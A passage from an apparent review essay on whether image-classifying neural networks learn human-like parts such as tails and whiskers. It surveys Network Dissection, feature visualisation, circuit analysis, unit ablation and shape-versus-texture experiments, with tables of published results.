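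|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| All described units | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |

Units for colours and textures appear in early layers and units for objects in later ones, as the edges-to-objects account predicts. On that account, networks also assemble objects from parts, but no layer here has mostly part units. By the third layer there are already 109 object units and only 13 part units. The training task may explain some of this, since a bed is part of a bedroom in roughly the way a tail is part of a cat.

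In both studies, networks seem to learn the components that help with their task, which explains an apparent conflict between the results. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found fewer parts in a network trained on scenes than in one trained on objects, while Bau and colleagues found more detectors in networks trained on scenes. Network Dissection counts detectors for every type of concept, not only parts, and detecting ovens helps a network recognise kitchens. Bau and colleagues also tested a network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs. It never received colour as input, and it developed almost no colour detectors.

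### How much the counts establish

Freiesleben finds Network Dissection impressive as a story but weak in its details. Even the best units that Bau and colleagues show score only about 0.3 for matching the outlines, and he objects that they set the threshold for a match at 0.04 without explaining why. In ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of units pass even this threshold, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. Some concepts match many units, up to 37 for *airplane*. He also objects that overlap can't show whether the network uses a unit to recognise the concept, because testing that requires removing units.

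Bau and colleagues defend the threshold of 0.04 by pointing out that changing it affects how many units count as detectors but not how the networks rank. That is a good enough reason to use it for comparing networks, but it doesn't justify calling a particular unit a tail detector, which is the claim that matters here.

The 37 airplane units are less of a problem for the idea that networks learn concepts. The genetic algorithm did better than the best single units because different units covered different views of a part. Airplanes also look different from below and from the side, so the airplane units may cover different views too. The duplication does count against the idea that each concept has its own single unit.

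*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) gives better evidence that these labels are too strong. One common test calls a unit an object detector if at least three quarters of the 60 images that activate it most show the same object. Gale and colleagues recorded AlexNet's responses to 721,536 photographs, about 720 in each of 1,000 classes, so 60 images cover at most a twelfth of an average class. When they counted hits and false alarms over all the images, the most selective units missed many members of their class, responded to many images from other classes, or both. The same was true of units that Network Dissection had identified as detectors in two other networks. Gale and colleagues tested whole objects, but Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found the same pattern for parts, with units looking much more like detectors in their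 strongest responses than over a whole collection of images.

A unit's label may also be more specific than what the unit tracks. Zhou and colleagues further trained an object-trained AlexNet on scenes and compared its units' labels before and after. Of the 256 fifth-layer units, 139 kept their label. Among the 117 that changed, the new concept usually resembled the old one in shape (47 units), texture (31) or colour (18), and only 13 moved to a similar type of object. One unit's label changed from white dogs to waterfalls. That unit may never have tracked dogs in particular, which fits Chapman's description of networks as long lists of shallow patterns.

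### Rotating the units

If the labels are so loose, any quantity calculated from a layer might match some concept about as well as a unit does. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating AlexNet's fifth layer. A rotation replaces the 256 units with 256 weighted mixtures of them, from which the originals can be recovered exactly. With two units, one for tails and one for wheels, a rotation of 45 degrees gives their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. The sum responds to tails and wheels alike, and the difference is positive for one and negative for the other, so neither mixture is a tail detector even though no information is lost.

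After a random rotation replaced all 256 units with mixtures of them, the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. If the matches came only from a low threshold and a long list of concepts, the mixtures should have matched as many concepts as the units did. Freiesleben accepts that the match between units and concepts isn't random. Training tends to line up single units with things people can name, even though the error function doesn't reward this.

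The rotated layer contains the same information as the original, and a network can use it about equally well. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers above it, accuracy on scenes reached 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without. Batch normalisation, a routine training step that rescales activations, also sharply reduced the number of detectors, while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%.

Two networks can hold the same information and give the same answers even though one has five times as many single-unit detectors as the other. A count of these detectors therefore partly measures how a network arranges what it has learned, and a missing whisker unit is weak evidence that the network hasn't learned whiskers. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't find groups of units that jointly represent a concept.

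### Newer networks

Researchers still use the overlap score, and reported values are still low. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) treats it as an established measure and extends it to labels that join concepts with "and", "or" and "and not". *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), which also uses combined labels, reports average scores of about 0.07 to 0.19.

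Several recent studies of newer networks label units using whole images instead of outlines. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) examined four vision transformers with 12 layers of 768 units each. For each unit, they collected the images that activated it most, out of 113,305, and used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, to choose the best-fitting of 20,000 common English words. Colours dominated the first layers, textures were common in the middle, and objects and living things dominated towards the end. This order was much like that in ResNet-50, although nothing in a vision transformer's design forces it.

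These results provide little evidence about parts. Dorszewski and colleagues sorted the labels into nine categories, none of which is for parts. A method that works from whole images also has trouble distinguishing a cat's tail from a cat, because nearly every photograph that shows the tail also shows the cat. About 310 to 330 units per layer received a label, but that number is largely a result of the rule that a unit's score had to beat the average for its layer.

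*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) has a category for animal parts. It compares ResNet-50 with a more extensively trained version of the same network, which has more units for whole animals and fewer for animal parts, including 146 units with dog labels in its last layer. More extensive training may therefore shift single units from parts towards whole classes, though one pair of networks is limited evidence. *LINE* (2026) gives similar examples from a standard vision transformer. Its labels for late units include "badger", "meerkat" and "killer whale", but competing methods often choose very different words for the same unit.

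In vision transformers, a unit's activity could match the position of a part perfectly and still leave some doubt about what the unit represents, because every patch exchanges information with the others. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) describes how a model's representation of one part can carry information about the whole object. A unit that is active only on the patches showing a cat's tail might therefore represent the fact that the animal is a cat. The paper's remedy is to process each part separately, with the rest of the object hidden.

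Other methods do not require each concept to have its own unit. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions in Vision DNN* (2023) contrasts Network Dissection with an approach that represents each concept by a weighted set of units, sometimes limited to 16. Rawlekar and Gupta (2026), in *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery*, divide an object into regions along the boundaries visible in the image. They then pool the activity of many units of a self-supervised vision transformer within each region and use the pooled activity to group the regions into parts.

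## Tracing and removing units inside the network

Comparing a unit's activity with outlined parts shows where the unit fires, but not what in that area makes it fire or whether the network relies on the unit to label the photograph. Researchers generate images that excite the unit and examine the weights that feed it to find out what drives it. They then switch the unit off to test whether the network relies on it.

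### Pictures that excite a unit

Activation maximisation resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. A program starts from random noise, runs it through the network and reads the activation a of the chosen unit. It then calculates how much a slight increase in each pixel value xᵢ would raise or lower a, and changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises it:

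new xᵢ = old xᵢ + η · ∂a/∂xᵢ

The constant η sets the size of the step, and the program repeats the step many times.

For a first-layer unit at one position, the slope ∂z/∂xᵢ is the weight wᵢ in the formula for z given earlier. Each step therefore adds a faint copy of the filter to the patch, and the picture comes to look like the filter. In deeper layers, the slopes depend on which earlier units are active, and that changes with the image. Runs that start from different images can therefore end with different pictures for the same unit.

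Without constraints, the method mostly produces noise. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an online article, describes fine repeating patterns that excite a unit strongly but look like nothing recognisable, and relates them to adversarial examples. To remove these patterns, researchers blur the image at each step, penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or shift and rotate the image slightly before each step so that only robust patterns remain. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several such constraints to make the pictures more recognisable than earlier ones. That aim is sensible, but it means that researchers chose the method partly because it produced pictures they could recognise. Some later versions use a second network trained on real images to keep the pictures realistic, so it may be unclear which details come from the unit and which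 from the second network.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) trace many of researchers' intuitions about networks to these pictures. The generated pictures are persuasive because they contain only what raised the unit's activation, whereas a photograph that excites a tail unit also contains a cat and perhaps a sofa, and any of these could be responsible. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue that generating a picture this way establishes a causal link between what it shows and the unit's response. They consider it quite strong evidence when the picture shows a dog's head and the photographs that excite the unit most do too.

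But a single picture can mislead about what a unit detects. The picture for one unit in the middle of Google's InceptionV1 network looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes and downward-curving edges. *Feature Visualization* then generates several pictures for the same unit, with an added term that rewards differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes and one had upward-curving edges, which suggests that the unit mostly responds to fur texture rather than to dogs' heads. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with a texture and colour close to dog fur. However, the added term can introduce irrelevant details, such as eyes, to make the pictures differ.

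Another InceptionV1 unit responds to the eyes and whiskers of cats, but also to furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues say that these have no subtle property in common and call such units polysemantic. InceptionV1 has therefore learned something about what whiskers look like, but this unit's activation alone isn't enough for the next layer to distinguish a photograph of a cat from one of a car.

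### Controlled tests of the pictures

Geirhos and colleagues showed how badly the pictures can mislead by building a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but produces a picture of a donut. They took a feather unit F and a donut unit D from InceptionV1's last layer, and trained a classifier E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for generated images. They then wired these into three new units, which amount to

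B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

where k is a large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. For a generated image, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. Doing this for every unit in the last layer let Geirhos and colleagues shuffle all the pictures, while the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also used a different trick to give all 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50 nearly the same picture with no loss of accuracy. It works because generated images excite units far more than any photograph does.

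This kind of tampering has to be deliberate, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary InceptionV1. If a generated picture for *cat* shows what the network responds to in cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. For each layer, they measured the similarity between the two sets of activations on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes, such as cats and pizza. The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

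The test shows that a picture can look right to people and still reach a high score by an unusual route through the network. It covered only output-layer units, so it doesn't show whether a picture of a dog's head from the middle of the network is equally unreliable.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the problem has no general solution. Even a perfect version of the method would find only the images with the highest and lowest activations. For any unit, another could share those extremes but behave so differently between them that predictions based on the pictures would be no better than always guessing the midpoint. This worst-case result doesn't imply that the pictures usually mislead. Geirhos and colleagues still recommend using them alongside real photographs to explore a network, but not to confirm what a unit does.

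### A dog's head in the weights

Reading the weights avoids much of this difficulty, because the weights determine how a unit responds to photographs as well as to generated images. In a convolutional network, a unit's value at position p, before rectification, is

z(p) = b + Σⱼ Σ_d wⱼ(d) · aⱼ(p + d)

where aⱼ(p + d) is the activation of unit j in the layer below at an offset d from p. Each pair of connected units therefore has a small grid of weights, with one weight for each offset. A positive weight means that activity at that offset excites the later unit, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it. If researchers know what the earlier units respond to, they can read off what the later unit needs and where it needs it. Olah and colleagues call a group of units and the weights between them a circuit.

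Olah and colleagues' clearest example is a unit that responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. It takes input from cruder curve units in the layer below, each connected to it by a five-by-five grid of weights. When a cruder unit has the same orientation as the later unit, the positive weights in its grid lie along a curve, so the later unit adds up short pieces of curve where a full curve would have them. Cruder units with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path. They set new weights by hand from this description, and the resulting units behaved much like the originals.

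The same reading applied to a four-layer circuit for dogs' heads gives the strongest case for human-like parts. Earlier units respond to things like eyes, snouts and fur, and for three layers the network keeps separate units for dogs facing left and dogs facing right. A left-facing unit excites the left-facing units in the next layer and inhibits the right-facing ones, and right-facing units do the opposite. Units for a head joined to a neck have positive weights for the head only on the correct side. Finally, a unit that takes positive input from both pathways responds to a dog's head facing either way. Its positive weights for the two directions extend from the centre towards different sides, so that the snouts meet at the same point.

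This somewhat surprised Olah and colleagues, because the network could more easily have looked for a jumble of eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. Chapman's description of networks as long lists of shallow patterns wouldn't predict this result either. However, eyes and snouts also influence the later head units more directly, so the separate pathways aren't the whole mechanism.

InceptionV1's car detector is simpler, with positive weights for wheels at the bottom of its grid and windows at the top, so it should respond less to an upside-down car. In the next layer, the network spreads its information about cars over several units that mainly respond to dogs, rather than keeping a dedicated car unit. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and think it saves units. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can distinguish them. A search for single-unit car detectors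 would succeed in one layer and fail in the next, even though the network still had the information.

These circuits show that training on whole-image labels can produce a unit that combines familiar parts in roughly the right arrangement, but not how common such units are. The essay presents three circuits from one network, chosen as illustrations, and the dog-head circuit comes from a network that had to distinguish over a hundred breeds of dog. A later article on the first five layers of InceptionV1 added eye detectors and crude detectors for very small heads, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed. Olah and colleagues say that thousands of hours of studying units convinced them that most are understandable, but they call their general claims speculative. They also describe their evidence that other networks develop the same units as anecdotal, and it concerns low-level features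 such as curves.

Freiesleben complains that research on concepts in networks tends to offer anecdotes instead of testable hypotheses. This objection applies less to circuits than to pictures, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. But Olah and colleagues had not yet tested such predictions on the dog-head circuit when they published *Zoom In*.

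### Removing units

A circuit can be perfectly readable and still contribute little to the final label. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, cast doubt on the importance of units that respond to a single class. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for tabbies and 1 for everything else scores 0.5, and a unit that responds only to tabbies scores 1. Morcos and colleagues then removed units by fixing their activations at zero. Removing highly selective units from convolutional networks did no more damage than removing unselective ones. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a small collection with ten classes, it tended to do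 less, with a correlation of −0.43 between selectivity and damage.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed this for overall accuracy but found large losses in particular classes. They removed units one at a time from AlexNet and ResNet-18 and measured accuracy separately for each class. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, removing a fifth-layer unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered it by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Averaging over 365 classes hides such losses, because a drop of 23 points in one class lowers the overall figure by only 23/365, or 0.06 points. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the *waterfall* class by 50 points. In an AlexNet trained on objects, removing a wheel unit lowered accuracy most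 for classes in which wheels are an important part.

For more than half of the fifth-layer units in the scene network, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Picking the worst of 365 results makes any unit look more important than it is, since some class will do badly by chance. But Zhou and colleagues also removed random mixtures of units, where chance could have the same effect, and the worst losses were smaller. Removing the five units that mattered most for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing the top ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

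Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, ran a similar experiment on VGG-16, again with 365 kinds of scene. They ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on a given class in the training photographs, then tested groups of units on new photographs. For ski resorts, the four most important units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four lowered the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing would give 50%. The table shows the effect of removing larger groups.

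| Units removed | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Twenty units are thus nearly sufficient for recognising ski resorts, and they have almost no effect on recognising other classes. The pattern held across the 365 classes. Removing the top 20 units for a class reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

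This meets much of Freiesleben's second condition, that removing the piece should remove the concept's effect on the prediction. But it leaves some doubt about what the concept is. Nearly every bedroom contains pillows, sheets and a headboard as well as a bed, so removing a unit that tracked the texture of bedding would impair recognition of the same classes. Telling a bed unit from a bedding unit would require photographs of bare bed frames, or of sheets on a washing line.

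Bau and colleagues got more specific results from generators, networks that turn random numbers into pictures. In a generator of outdoor church scenes, removing 20 tree units removed more than half of the tree pixels and left other objects intact. The network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Activating door units added doors where a building could have one, for example in place of a window, but not in the sky. In a generator of kitchens, the layer with the most matched units had 41 matched to parts of objects and 19 to whole objects. This supports Freiesleben's expectation that generating images requires more concepts than labelling them.

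### What a small loss means

If removing one unit, such as the imagined tail unit, doesn't change a network's answer, the unit may be idle or another unit may duplicate it. Suppose a network answers "cat" when the evidence for it adds up to more than 3, and a photograph provides 4.5, including 1 from each of two tail units. Removing just one of them leaves 3.5, so the answer is still "cat". Removing both leaves 2.5, and the answer changes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found some units that mattered for most classes, some that mattered for particular classes and some that didn't seem to matter at all. Some units in the last group could have been duplicates.

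Some training methods encourage duplication. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, so a network does better if it doesn't depend on any single one. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to AlexNet's fifth layer, the damage from removing any one unit there shrank greatly, but the damage from removing units in the fourth layer, which had no dropout, grew. The damage also depends on how researchers remove the unit. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a unit at its average activation did more harm than fixing it at zero.

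A large loss in performance after removing a unit can also be misleading, because the other units learned their weights while that unit was present. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that removal therefore can't show whether the network needed to learn such a unit. They tested this by adding a term to the usual cross-entropy loss during training, equal to −α times the average class selectivity of the units. A negative α penalises selective units and a positive α rewards them.

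Suppressing selectivity did little harm to accuracy. In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, it improved accuracy on new images by over 2%. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy. Reducing it by a factor of about 20, almost to zero, lowered accuracy by about 2%. Rewarding selectivity significantly reduced accuracy in every network they tried. They also checked whether selectivity had merely shifted from single units to mixtures of units, as in the rotation described in the previous section, but even the most selective mixtures they could find had become less selective.

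Suppressing selectivity for classes also restricts selectivity for parts, though the two are different. Suppose a wheel unit averages 1 on two classes out of ten and 0 on the rest. Its class selectivity is (1 − 1/9) / (1 + 1/9), or 0.8. A network whose average selectivity is close to zero can have few such units, yet it can still classify images almost as well as an ordinary network. This is consistent with the removal studies, because networks trained in the ordinary way do come to depend on units for beds and snow, but a network that can't develop selective units learns to do the task another way.

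### Circuits in vision transformers

Vision transformers are harder to trace because their units are more often polysemantic and every patch exchanges information with hundreds of others. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) handles the polysemantic units with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few items, called *latents*, from a large learned dictionary. The paper traces connections between latents instead of between units.

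They examined 200 latents per layer in three models and labelled about 6,600 by hand. Two of the models, CLIP and the self-supervised DINOv2, were trained without class labels. In the standard vision transformer, latents in early layers respond to colours and lines, and those in later layers respond to parts and objects. One latent in the middle of that network responds to the foreheads of many animals, even though they look different. Sixteen people with no experience in the field rated latents and units blind, and found the latents easier to interpret in every layer.

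To trace a circuit, the researchers start with a class score m and work backwards. They estimate how much an earlier latent u affects the score by way of a later latent d as

effect = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

where u′ is the typical (median) activation of u. If the score rises by 2 for each unit of d, d rises by 0.5 for each unit of u, and u is 3 above its median, the effect is 3. They keep the few latents in the last layer with the largest effects on the score, then the latents in the layer below with the largest effects on those, and so on down to the first layer.

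For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the resulting circuit contains mostly latents for green in the early layers, then latents for round shapes and round fruit, and finally one that responds only to Granny Smiths. The circuit for a freight car combines latents for wheels, containers and graffiti. People would mention wheels too, but graffiti is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. The researchers removed one shortcut latent for each of seven classes. Overall accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%, and the network's average score for telling images of the real object from images with only the shortcut rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

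To check how much of the network's behaviour the circuits account for, the researchers also set every latent outside a circuit to its median and measured how much of the class score remained. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, 94% remained for the standard vision transformer, compared with 61% for circuits made of ordinary units and 30% for randomly chosen latents. The links between latents accounted for less. Removing a circuit's latents in one layer reduced the activity of its later latents by 55% on average, so much of that activity came from elsewhere.

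This method finds parts more easily than arrangements. To keep the circuits small enough to read, the researchers average each latent's activity over all the patches, which discards where in the image it was active. The weights of InceptionV1's car detector show that it responds to wheels below windows, but the freight-car circuit shows only that wheels count towards the label, not whether they have to be underneath the container.

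## Altering the image to see what the network relies on

Researchers can also test a network without removing units, by altering a photograph and recording how the network's label changes. They don't need access to the units for this, and people can take the same test.

In an early example, Khurshudov gave CaffeNet a photograph of a sofa with a leopard-print cover, to test his suspicion that networks recognise jaguars and leopards by their spots alone. The network's top label was *jaguar*, although it also has a class for couches. He also tried several commercial image-recognition services, and all of them failed once he turned the sofa on its side. The CaffeNet result shows that spots can be enough for the label *jaguar* when there is no animal in the picture. A single example can't show how often this happens, or whether the network had also learned something about a jaguar's body that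 the spots outweighed.

### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos et al. (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, turned this idea into a controlled experiment. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another, to give objects the texture of something else. One picture has the outline of a cat and the cracked grey skin of an elephant. A standard ResNet-50 assigned probabilities of 63.9% to *Indian elephant*, 26.4% to *indri* (a lemur) and 9.6% to *black swan*, leaving about 0.1% for the other 997 classes, including every kind of cat.

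The full test has 1,200 such pictures in 16 everyday categories, including a bear made of aluminium cans and an airplane filled with clock faces. According to Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, people named the shape almost every time, while four networks tended to name the texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) reports that people have a 95% preference for shape and that ResNet-50 typically classifies by texture on 70 to 80% of trials.

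Researchers summarise the answers as a *shape bias*:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network classifies 1,000 of these images, and its answer matches the shape in 130, the texture in 470 and neither in 400. Its shape bias is 130/600, or 21.7%, because the calculation leaves out the 400 images where its answer matched neither. A network that matched the shape in 13 images, the texture in 47 and neither in the other 940 would also score 21.7%.

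A network's shape bias can rise just because the network gets worse at textures. If the first network's texture answers fell from 470 to 130 and its shape answers stayed at 130, its shape bias would rise to 50%. Doshi and colleagues criticise the measure for this reason and use a version that adjusts for how many shapes the network gets right. Scores from different papers may not be comparable, because papers add up the answers differently. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), for example, calculates a shape bias for each category and reports the median.

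The experiment shows that a standard ResNet-50 weighs shape against texture differently than people do. The network may still use shape, since even a network that uses both cues has to give one answer when they conflict.

### A classifier that sees only small patches

Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge, who both worked on the elephant-skin experiment, also built a network that can't use the arrangement of an object's parts at all. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, describe this network, BagNet, as a simple variant of ResNet-50. It scores each small patch of the image separately for every class, then adds up the scores:

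total for class c = s_c(patch 1) + s_c(patch 2) + … + s_c(patch n)

The order of the terms doesn't change a sum, so a patch that looks like a cat's ear adds the same amount to the total for *cat* whether it comes from the top or the bottom of the picture.

With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2% of a 224-by-224 image, BagNet had the correct class among its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With 17-by-17-pixel patches, it did about as well as AlexNet. Doshi and colleagues report that its top choice was correct 61.3% of the time with 33-pixel patches, 55.1% with 17-pixel patches and 41.4% with 9-pixel patches, while guessing among the 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. A 9-pixel patch has room for a bit of fur or a corner of an eye.

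A network can therefore do well on ImageNet without using the arrangement of ears, whiskers and tail. It may still use the parts themselves, since a 33-pixel patch from a photograph of a whole cat can hold an ear, or one side of the muzzle with its whiskers.

Brendel and Bethge go further, suggesting that deep networks improved on older patch-counting methods mostly through better fine-tuning rather than a different strategy. BagNet can't establish this, because a strategy that works for one network may not be the one other networks use.

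### Outlines, silhouettes and scrambled shapes

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested how well AlexNet and VGG-19 could recognise objects from their shape when the usual surface was missing. Neither network's first choice was correct for any of 40 outline drawings, and VGG-19 had the right label in its top five for only two. VGG-19 often suggested *envelope*, perhaps because a white envelope with writing on it also consists of thin dark lines on white. Both networks' first choices were also wrong for all 20 glass figurines, and their answers included *web site* for a goose and *can opener* for a polar bear.

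Solid black silhouettes were much easier. VGG-19 had the correct label in its top five for 20 of 40 and ranked it first for 12. All the silhouettes have the same black surface, so the network must have learned something about shape. Colour still mattered, as the number correct fell to 7 when the silhouettes were white on black and to 9 when they were red on white. VGG-19 recognised a black cannon, but its top five for the red version included *fire engine* instead.

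VGG-19 recognised 13 of the 20 man-made objects but only 7 of the 20 animals. Baker and colleagues suggest this is because a single piece of contour, such as the claw of a hammer, often identifies a tool, whereas animals differ more in their proportions.

They found a similar split when they filled the silhouettes with the textures of other objects. VGG-19 gave a higher probability to the shape's label than to the texture's for 14 of the 20 man-made objects, but for only 3 of the 20 animals. This is better evidence that networks recognise cats by their fur than an average over bottles, chairs and airplanes is. The experiment also shows that the shape-bias formula can be misleading. VGG-19's first choice matched the shape for 5 pictures, the texture for 4 and neither for 31. The formula leaves out those 31 and gives 5/9, or 56%, which looks like a slight preference for shape.

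Baker and colleagues separated local from overall shape using silhouettes of a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin, all of which VGG-19 recognised. They first rearranged the pieces of each silhouette while keeping most of the local contours. VGG-19 still ranked the correct label in its top five for five of the six, and for the shirt its top five included *sweatshirt*. People who saw the scrambled shapes for one second recognised 28%. They then left the pieces in place but gave the silhouettes a saw-toothed edge. People recognised 92% of these, and VGG-19 recognised none.

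From this, Baker and colleagues conclude that deep convolutional networks have no access to global object shapes. Six silhouettes and one network are too few for such a general claim. Scrambling also lowered VGG-19's average probability for the correct label, which was 2.26 times as high for the intact silhouettes. That drop could come from the new arrangement or from contours damaged at the cuts. The saw teeth may have supplied misleading evidence as well as removing the original edge, since VGG-19 often answered with curly-haired dogs such as poodles. The scrambled shapes do show that VGG-19 could name most of these objects without their parts in the right places.

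### Confident answers from scattered pixels

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) use the term *overinterpretation* for cases where a network finds strong evidence for a class in something people see as meaningless. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels. Their program masks one pixel at a time, choosing the one whose removal least reduces the network's confidence in its original answer, until 5% of the image is left, or about 51 of the 1,024 pixels.

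A ResNet-18 labelled 94.8% of these remnants correctly, compared with 95.2% of the full images, and its average confidence was slightly higher on the remnants. Four people who looked at 100 remnants got 19.2% right, where guessing would give 10%. On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed about 9% of an image on average to reach 90% confidence, and the pixels it needed were often outside the object. For a pizza they were mostly on the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

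These results show that a confident answer can't be taken as a sign that the network has found a face, an ear or any other part. What else they show is limited, because the program uses the network itself to pick the pixels most likely to keep its answer unchanged. When 5% of the pixels were chosen at random, the same kind of ResNet-18 did no better than guessing. A second ResNet-18, trained from a different random start, labelled only 25.8% of the first network's remnants correctly. Most of the evidence in a remnant therefore seems specific to the network that selected it.

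Carter and colleagues reply that the pixels must contain real patterns, because new networks trained only on such remnants reach about 95% accuracy on the remnants of new images. Some of the pixels do contain real patterns, since networks trained and tested on randomly chosen pixels got about half the images right. But the choice of pixels depends on the first network's answer, so their positions may reveal that answer to the new network.

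A network that can manage with 51 pixels may also use others when it is given the full photograph. Different sets of pixels can each be sufficient, like the two tail units in the earlier example, so a network that can do without a cat's ears may still use them when they are visible.

### Weakening one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that researchers have drawn the wrong conclusion from the elephant-skin cat. An image with conflicting cues shows which one the network follows, but not how much it relies on each in an ordinary photograph, where the cues agree.

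Critics also find fault with the pictures. Style transfer copies more than texture, so a boat repainted with a chair's "texture" also has some of the chair's colours and contours. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows more examples and marks the leaked shapes with white lines. The texture covers the background as well as the object, so the network gets more texture than shape. People in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

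Burgert and colleagues therefore weaken one cue at a time and measure the loss. They used 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, and made four altered versions of each:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles, which are about 75 pixels across.
- To disrupt local shape as well, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, whose tiles are about 37 pixels across.
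- To reduce texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the photograph to greyscale.

Twenty people took part. Each saw only one version of a given photograph, for 200 milliseconds, and then chose from 16 written category names or clicked "not clear". The networks classified the same images, and a network's answer counted as correct only if it assigned the right category a probability above 0.5. The table shows accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

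| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Standard vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| Swin transformer | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
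| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

With basic training, ResNet-50 kept only 28% of its accuracy after the 6 × 6 shuffle. Shuffling the pieces preserves texture, meaning fine patterns, so it should have done little harm if the network recognised objects mainly by texture. Counting the most probable category as the answer raises the figure to 36%, which is still a large loss. Burgert and colleagues repeated the comparison on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found that 88% of the classes depended more on local shape than on texture. As one would expect, the classes that depended unusually little on local shape included corn, stone walls, spiders' webs and zebras.

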